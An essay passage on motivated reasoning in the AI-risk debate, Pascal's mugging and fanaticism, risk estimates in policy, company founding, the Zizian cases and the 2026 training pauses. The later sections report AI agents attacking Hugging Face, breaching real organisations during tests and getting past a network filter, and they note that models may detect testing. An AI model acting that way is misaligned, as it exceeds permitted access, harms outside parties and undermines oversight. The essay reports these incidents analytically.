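Approval from friends may matter as much as money. The Alignment Forum essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes how people find it rewarding both to reach correct answers and to reach answers their peers like, and don't clearly distinguish the two. Caring about the truth protects them only partly. Someone whose partner, housemates and colleagues all work on AI safety has a lot to lose by deciding that the danger is small, as does a founder whose colleagues gave up secure jobs to join his start-up if he decides that it is large.

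The wish to be important can also bias people towards either alarm or optimism about AI. Thaler (2020), in *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning*, notes that earlier experiments found people reasoning towards flattering beliefs about themselves, such as how intelligent or public-spirited they are. It is as flattering to think that one is saving humanity from extinction as to think that one is building the machines that will end poverty.

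### An accusation that fits both sides

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu want their company, Mechanize, to automate labour, and they could lose a great deal if governments restricted AI for fear of extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to an institute that relies on donors, many of whom fear extinction. All five have a reason to want the conclusion they defend.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in the position of Mechanize's founders would reject the extinction argument 97% of the time if it was unsound and 95% of the time if it was sound. Suppose people in the position of MIRI's leaders would defend it 97% of the time if it was sound and 95% of the time if it was unsound. The founders' rejection then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.95/0.97, and the MIRI leaders' defence multiplies them by 0.97/0.95, so together they leave the odds unchanged.

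A reader who mentions only one of these motives will discount only one side's testimony, and will then seem to have evidence for the other. But an accusation of bias, like Adler's theory, could explain any behaviour. If we would accuse Barnett of bias for rejecting the argument and Soares of bias for accepting it, we learn nothing about the argument from either accusation, and we still have to examine their reasons.

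Barnett was already complaining in 2024, before Mechanize existed, that MIRI made too few predictions. In 2000, Yudkowsky co-founded what became MIRI with the aim of building a superintelligence, and he later came to fear one. Each man's opinion seems to have come before the livelihood that now depends on it, which slightly favours selection over motivated reasoning as the original cause of their opinions. Their jobs could still make it harder for them to change their minds.

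Testimony is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, but people in this debate disagree about what those interests are. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, some listeners think the warning hurts the company and is therefore a real admission, while others think it advertises how powerful the company's technology is.

### Remedies and how well they work

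In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that might distort judgements of AI risk, choosing ones that had been independently replicated. They included the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over events), optimism bias, and escalation of commitment (continuing with a failing plan because one has already invested in it). After a prospective co-author worried that AI researchers wouldn't know the psychology, Critch left the list out of the paper he was writing. He published the list several years later.

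Most of Critch's examples concern developers who underestimate the danger. He explained this focus by saying that overestimating it didn't seem to be holding AI back. That may be a good reason to worry more about underestimating the danger, but it doesn't show that underestimating it is more common. A list like Critch's is useful only if people apply it to their own side, and a sceptic could write a similar one for pessimists. For instance, vivid stories make a disaster easier to imagine, and people who have publicly predicted one can become increasingly committed to their prediction.

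Having to justify one's opinions reduces some biases. But in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, politicians were more resistant than the public to attempts to reduce their bias, even though they justify their opinions for a living. The best-known people in the AI debate may respond more like politicians, since they too have to defend a familiar position in front of supporters.

Bets make it costly to state opinions one doesn't hold. A bet on extinction seems impossible, because nobody could collect the winnings, but the pessimist can take the money in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, a person who expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − *p* gains from this deal if

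$100 > (1 − p) × $200

which means that *p*, their credence in the end of the world by 2030, must be above 50%. But repaying double after 13 years amounts to an interest rate of only about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who thought extinction was impossible might accept the same terms as a cheap loan. Bets on dated events that both people will live to see are more informative, though a person who sincerely believes what suits them will bet on it too.

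People who disagree can also state their cruxes in advance, so that neither side can decide afterwards that an inconvenient result doesn't count. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk did this together and hardly changed their estimates. That doesn't show that the method fails to reduce bias, because they may already have been reasoning well from different priors, with little bias to reduce.

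### A study that could settle the question

Bayes' rule suggests a way to detect motivated reasoning without knowing anyone's priors. The order in which people receive the same information shouldn't affect what they finally believe, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 2 gives the same result as multiplying by 2 and then by 3. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) apply this idea to real ballot propositions by randomly varying when people learn who has endorsed a proposition. If people who know the endorsements from the start reach different conclusions from those who learn them later, the endorsements have probably changed how they interpreted the other information.

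Researchers could adapt the design to AI. Staff from companies, safety organisations and universities would read the same report on how often a model broke a rule. Half would learn before reading it, and half afterwards, that a government will decide whether to restrict AI based partly on such results. They would then predict how often the next model will break the rule, which could be checked within months. If company staff predicted fewer violations when they learned of the plan before reading the report, and safety staff predicted more, both groups would be showing signs of motivated reasoning, and the researchers could compare the size of the effect between them. They should also ask how much each person had already heard about the arguments, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did at Harvard.

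Measuring the effect of joining a community requires a different method. Suppose a safety fellowship has 200 suitable applicants for 100 places and chooses among them by lottery. Both groups start with a median credence of 15% in an AI catastrophe. Two years later, the median is 30% among the fellows and 18% among the other applicants. Selection can't explain the difference, because chance decided who joined. The fellows might be more worried because they have learned more about the subject. That explanation is more likely if they have also become better at predicting how AI models behave, while loyalty or career interests are more likely if they haven't. An AI company could use a similar lottery for its research internships to test whether working there makes people less worried without improving their predictions.

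## How claims that cannot be checked shape decisions

People often have to act before they know whether a claim is true. Calculating expected value works well for risks such as house fires, but it leads to strange conclusions about what to do when a claim is very unlikely to be true and the stakes are enormous. Philosophers still disagree about whether there is a good reason to reject those conclusions.

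### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, in a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

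The stranger is almost certainly lying. But Yudkowsky was considering a common way of assigning prior probabilities, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable the more symbols it takes to describe. Adding one more arrow hardly lengthens the threat but makes the number of victims incomparably larger, so the stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to use magic tomorrow to give Pascal extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the probability that the man can and will do this is one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and he values the money in the wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days (10¹⁸). Pascal can therefore expect 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days in return for the equivalent of one, so he hands over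 the wallet.

The same arithmetic applies to charity. Suppose a donor can either save a million lives for certain or give her money to a project that she thinks has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives. By her estimate, the project saves on average 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives, ten thousand times as many as the safe choice, although it will almost certainly save nobody.

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone should pay the stranger. He worried that an AI built to maximise expected value might take seriously a threat that a person would laugh at. The many-gods objection to Roko's basilisk helps here only if the opposite possibilities cancel out almost exactly. If the donor thinks the project's chance of saving 10³⁰ lives exceeds its chance of costing that many by just 10⁻²³, its expected value is still ten times that of the safe choice.

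### What it costs to refuse

One response is to cap how much any outcome can be worth. Suppose the value of saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 1 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving a million lives for certain is then worth about 0.001. Saving 10³⁰ lives is worth almost exactly 1, so a 10⁻²⁰ chance of it is worth only 10⁻²⁰, and the donor makes the safe choice.

The ceiling causes trouble when the safe choice is already very good. Saving a trillion lives is worth about 0.999 on this scale, so someone who could do that for certain would turn down a 99.8% chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such theories timid. They find a limit on badness even harder to believe than a limit on goodness, since another year of misery seems to matter no less after many others. A ceiling on the total value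 of the world would also make our choices depend on history. If enough people lived happily in ancient Egypt, we may already be near the ceiling, and a risk that would otherwise be worth taking today might not be.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities, as the French naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. If the cut-off is one in a million, a 1.1 in a million chance of saving a trillion lives counts as 1.1 million lives, but a 0.9 in a million chance counts as nothing. It is also unclear what the cut-off should apply to. In a lottery with ten million tickets and a different prize for each, every prize has a probability below the cut-off. Someone who ignored them all would think her ticket worthless even though she was certain to win something.

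To avoid this, she needs a rule for grouping outcomes. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule either produces fanatical verdicts of its own or makes her preferences circular. She might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a trader could then charge her a little for each exchange until she was back where she started with less money.

A third response, which Pascal tries early in Bostrom's dialogue, is to give larger promises lower credence. He gives a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would repay the money in his wallet tenfold, but thinks a 2,000-fold repayment far less likely. If our credence always fell at least as fast as the stake grew, a promise of 10³⁰ lives would get a credence of at most 10⁻³⁰, and could never be worth more than one life on average. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, people were already discussing low priors for large numbers of victims when the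 economist Robin Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's post in 2007. The idea has some justification, because if one person controls the fate of 10³⁰ others, almost nobody in that world has such control, so anyone who seems to have it should suspect a mistake.

But a person who reasons like this may be unable to change her mind. Suppose the mugger parts the clouds and writes her name across the sky. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing this because she is hallucinating, the sight can multiply her odds that he is telling the truth by at most a billion. Her credence rises from 10⁻³⁰ to no more than 10⁻²¹, and she still doesn't believe him. Yudkowsky considered a similar penalty for hypotheses that need a lot of computing to simulate, and noticed that it would favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop.

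A milder version of this response is to doubt our own calculations. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations of expected utility. This is sensible advice for the donor too, because a calculation that makes one project ten thousand times better than its best rival is more likely to contain a serious mistake than one that makes it twice as good. However, allowing for mistakes rules out every mugging only if the correction grows as fast as the promised rewards.

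### The case for accepting the result

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that a tiny probability of a large enough benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain. In his main example, a person can either spend $2,000 on bednets and prevent one death from malaria, or pay for research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it might allow infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson acknowledges that most people find it absurd to choose the research, but he replies that their intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

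Beckstead and Thomas show how a series of attractive choices can leave you with almost no chance of getting anything. In their example, you are dying, and God has given you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, but after 50,000 exchanges you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all. To avoid this, you must either refuse a much longer life at some point because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, points out that you could have stopped at ten billion years with a probability above 0.99. Most people would probably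 stop about there, but it is hard to say why the next exchange is worse than the one before.

Kosonen also explains an argument that uses a distant planet, shown here with small, invented numbers. You can create one happy life for certain or take a 19% chance of creating ten. The chance event that decides your gamble also decides how many happy lives there will be on the planet, which you can't affect. The planet will have none if your gamble would succeed and between one and nine if it would fail, and each number from one to nine has a probability of 9%.

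| Happy lives in total | If you play safe | If you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

Gambling is clearly better for the universe as a whole, because it moves 10 percentage points of probability from an outcome with one life to an outcome with ten. If the planet is irrelevant to your decision, gambling must also be better when we leave the planet out. Gambling on a 19% chance is not fanatical, but the argument works for any probability above zero if the prize is large enough and the planet has enough possible populations.

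This argument is harder to resist than the devil's offer because each step seems modest. But Kosonen shows that its two principles conflict if we extend them to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. One of them must therefore be false in general, and it may be the one the argument depends on. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, thinks the intuition against fanaticism is untenable anyway, because satisfying it in every case conflicts with other very plausible principles, such as the rule that preferences shouldn't be circular.

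Even if Wilkinson is right, the donor doesn't have to fund the project. His theory covers what she should do if the probability is 10⁻²⁰, but she has no evidence that it is 10⁻²⁰ rather than 10⁻⁴⁰. At 10⁻⁴⁰, the project would be almost worthless on average.

### Whether the extinction argument is a mugging

*Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the term applies only if the probability is very small and the stake very high. People sometimes dismiss work on AI risk as a Pascal's mugging, but its supporters reply that they put the probability of extinction at several per cent or more, not 10⁻²⁰. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Even the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate of 0.38% gives an expected loss of about 30 million.

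That reply is correct about the danger, but a donor also has to consider the chance that her money will help reduce it, which may be tiny. The article compares such cases with voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but voting isn't foolish if the result will affect millions of people. We can use past elections to estimate how often a single vote would matter, but nobody has a similar record for research on preventing extinction. The comparison therefore works only if other evidence shows that the research as a whole does some good.

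The argument comes closer to Pascal's mugging when its supporters count people who haven't been born. If 10³⁰ people might live in the future, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ saves 10¹⁰ lives on average. It then no longer matters much whether the risk is 10% or one in a million. Yudkowsky himself has said that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

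### Whether risk percentages should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates. They say there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk from large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability of at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a probability close to zero.

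We can't use forecasters' records on other questions to decide whom to trust about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. So if the true risk of extinction is one in a million, the second forecaster could have an excellent record and still overestimate that risk by a factor of ten thousand.

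The example is less helpful for choosing between 1% and 10%. If the second forecaster never went below 10%, the same formula gives about ten thousand forecasts. No individual is likely to make that many, but a large forecasting website might collect them. The more basic problem is that the forecasts would still be about other subjects.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the percentages. She works at Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has an interest in the answer. She objects that Narayanan and Kapoor also make predictions, but in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret differently. She also argues that numbers show how people would respond to new evidence. In her example, a sceptic gives extinction one chance in a million and a worried person gives it 10%. Both agree that a huge cyberattack using AI would increase their concern. The sceptic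 gives such an attack a 1% chance and says it would raise his estimate of extinction to one in a thousand.

Those figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his starting estimate. Hickman describes the change as tenfold, so perhaps she meant that he would move to one in 100,000, which would be consistent. The slip supports her point, because nobody could have noticed the contradiction if the sceptic had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and would become "rather less unlikely".

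Consistent estimates can still be wrong. Hickman's best example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in December 2021 and a 70% chance two weeks before it happened. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts, because wars are common enough for forecasters to build a track record.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the stronger objection that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, although they have just argued that nobody can estimate that risk. They also argue that people who want restrictions must supply the evidence, because governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it only assigns the burden of persuasion and isn't evidence that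 the risk is low.

How precise an estimate must be depends on the policy. Suppose, for illustration, that a government treats extinction as a loss of $1,000 trillion. Compulsory safety tests would cost $1 billion and remove a tenth of the risk. They are worth the money if

p × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion > $1 billion

which means that *p*, the probability of extinction, must be above 0.001%. Stopping AI development would cost $10 trillion and remove half of the risk, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 2%. The median superforecaster (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%) would both support the tests, but they would disagree about stopping. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore on firmest ground about the most expensive policies. For cheap ones, a government may not need to know who is right, and they too recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

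### Thresholds for action

The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI may advance so quickly that a risk becomes serious before there is strong evidence of it. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

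Agreeing in advance which observations would lead to which action can reduce the problem. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards if tests showed its models could do certain things, such as substantially help someone make a biological weapon. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

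People who disagree about the risk of extinction can support the same threshold for stopping. A sceptic who expects no model to reach it loses little by promising to stop there, and a pessimist gets a promise of action before the disaster. Both have to say what they expect to see, as critics have long asked defenders of the extinction argument to do. Choosing the threshold still relies on theory, because somebody has to decide which abilities would come before a catastrophe. Tests can also miss an ability, especially if a model detects that it is being tested.

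A promise is also weak if the company that made it can change it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its own safety framework. It still began releasing the model two days later, though it restricted cyber uses because the model had crossed that threshold.

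### Companies founded to make superintelligence safe

Some founders of the leading AI companies accepted much of the argument that superintelligence could be disastrous before starting them. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. That May, he wrote in an email to Elon Musk, who became a co-founder, that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had played a critical role in the decision to start the company.

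There is good evidence that the founders discussed the argument and took it seriously. Altman's own statement supports the inference that the argument caused them to start a company, but he may have wanted to build powerful AI anyway and found a flattering reason to do so. His 2015 email is better evidence than a press release because it was private, but he was also trying to persuade a rich man who feared Google's lead in AI.

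The argument also depended on other premises. Yudkowsky concluded from the danger that nobody should build a superintelligence, while Altman added the claim that somebody else would otherwise build one and concluded that he should help to do it. People could investigate that claim in 2015 because it was about companies and governments, although starting another company may have made it more likely to come true.

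Fear of superintelligence may explain why OpenAI began as a charity, but it can't by itself explain how the organisation grew, because money mattered too. OpenAI's backers announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Its leaders decided that they needed far more for computing, and in 2019 they created a company that could take money from investors.

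Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started their company in 2021, had more evidence. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes how some of them had measured steady improvements in language models as computing power and data increased. These measurements were evidence that AI would become much more capable, but not that it would be dangerous or that another company would make it safer.

### The Zizian cases

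The Zizians are a small group around Ziz LaSota, who was active in rationalist circles and later turned against MIRI. News reports have linked six deaths between 2022 and 2025 to people in or near the group. The court cases concern narrower questions than whether ideas about AI caused these deaths.

In November 2022, somebody stabbed Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, who was trying to evict tenants over unpaid rent. Lind survived and shot two people, killing one. Prosecutors charged two of the tenants with trying to murder him. In January 2025, before he could testify at their trial, an attacker killed him, and prosecutors charged another man with murder. Three days after Lind's death, US Border Patrol agent David Maland and a German passenger died in a shoot-out during a traffic stop in Vermont. In August 2025, a federal grand jury indicted the car's surviving occupant, Teresa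 Youngblut, on a charge of murdering Maland. Youngblut pleaded not guilty.

The people charged have not been convicted of these crimes and may be innocent. In 2025, LaSota was charged with offences such as trespassing and possessing weapons, but not with any of the killings.

An eviction, an upcoming trial and a traffic stop reportedly preceded the violence, and none of them required a belief about superintelligence. LaSota did write about AI, and about a decision theory on which people should never give in to threats. Some commentators infer that followers resisted landlords and police because of that theory. This is possible, but showing it would require evidence that the defendants believed the theory and acted on it, which a blog can't provide.

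Many thousands of people have read the same arguments about AI and decision theory without hurting anyone, so the ideas cannot by themselves explain the violence, though they may have played a part. Former acquaintances have said the group's members cut themselves off from family and friends, which could make any shared belief harder to question. The best explanation may differ from one defendant to another.

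### An argument that changes little

By contrast, Bostrom says the simulation argument has had only a subtle effect on his personal life. He says it has deepened his "existential humility". It has influenced his research more, because it limits what he can consistently believe about the future. This is one philosopher's account of himself, and he can't easily know how he would have lived without the argument.

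The simulation hypothesis is still a useful comparison because Bostrom gives it a substantial probability, far above anything in Pascal's mugging. It has little influence on daily life because people who believe it don't know what the simulators want, so they can't infer from it how to act. Hanson has proposed some practical consequences, but Bostrom thinks that they are weak and that other considerations partly cancel them.

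Bostrom thinks the possibility that simulators exist may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do, and may be relevant to how people should build one. If developers changed a design for that reason, an untestable claim would have influenced a very important decision.

### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but none of the leading companies announced a pause. In 2026 several of them stopped some of their work.

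After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 7 August it had said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, so that threshold, as well as the attack, may have contributed to these decisions.

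Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reports differ about which actions by its agents prompted the pause. The Press Trust of India connected it with an agent that had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed government websites over the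 summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for slowing down more generally in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Part of his case was that AI systems were beginning to help build better ones. This is partly an observation about current work, but any claim about where it will lead is a forecast. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The essay came out after the summer pauses, so it can't have caused them.

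The timing suggests that incidents prompted the pauses. The extinction argument was as well known in 2023 as in 2026, and the open letter asked for a similar pause, so the argument alone can't explain why companies paused in 2026 but not in 2023. By 2026, AI systems had also become far more capable, and companies faced public anger, possible lawsuits and official investigations. The companies' explanations mention safety, but we would expect that whatever their private reasons were.

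But people used the argument to interpret the incidents. An engineer who had never heard of misalignment might have treated the attack on Hugging Face as an ordinary security failure, repaired the network and continued training. OpenAI also had a threshold for cyber ability because people had worried about such systems before anyone could build them. The argument seems to have given companies a reason to prepare before the incidents gave them one to stop training.

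### Which decisions needed more than an argument

Of these decisions, Yudkowsky's 2010 ban on discussing the basilisk comes closest to being based only on an untestable claim. But he had also seen that the post upset readers, which is ordinary evidence of harm. He made the decision alone, and he gave up almost nothing by making it at the time.

Founding a company is much more expensive. Altman needed a rich partner, a rival to fear and researchers willing to join, and each had their own reasons. Pausing was also expensive, and companies that had heard the argument for years paused only after their systems had attacked somebody. The people involved in the Zizian cases lost an enormous amount, but isolation and loyalty to a group may have motivated them the way evidence or money motivated people elsewhere.

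The money or effort needed to act on an untestable claim only partly explains whether it influences decisions. The simulation hypothesis has had little effect even on decisions that require little of either. The claim also has to favour one action over another. The extinction argument does this only when combined with a belief about what other people will do, and that belief is often easier to check. For example, a founder who plans to start a company because they believe somebody worse will otherwise build a superintelligence could first ask who that would be, how far that person or group has got, and whether they would agree to stop.
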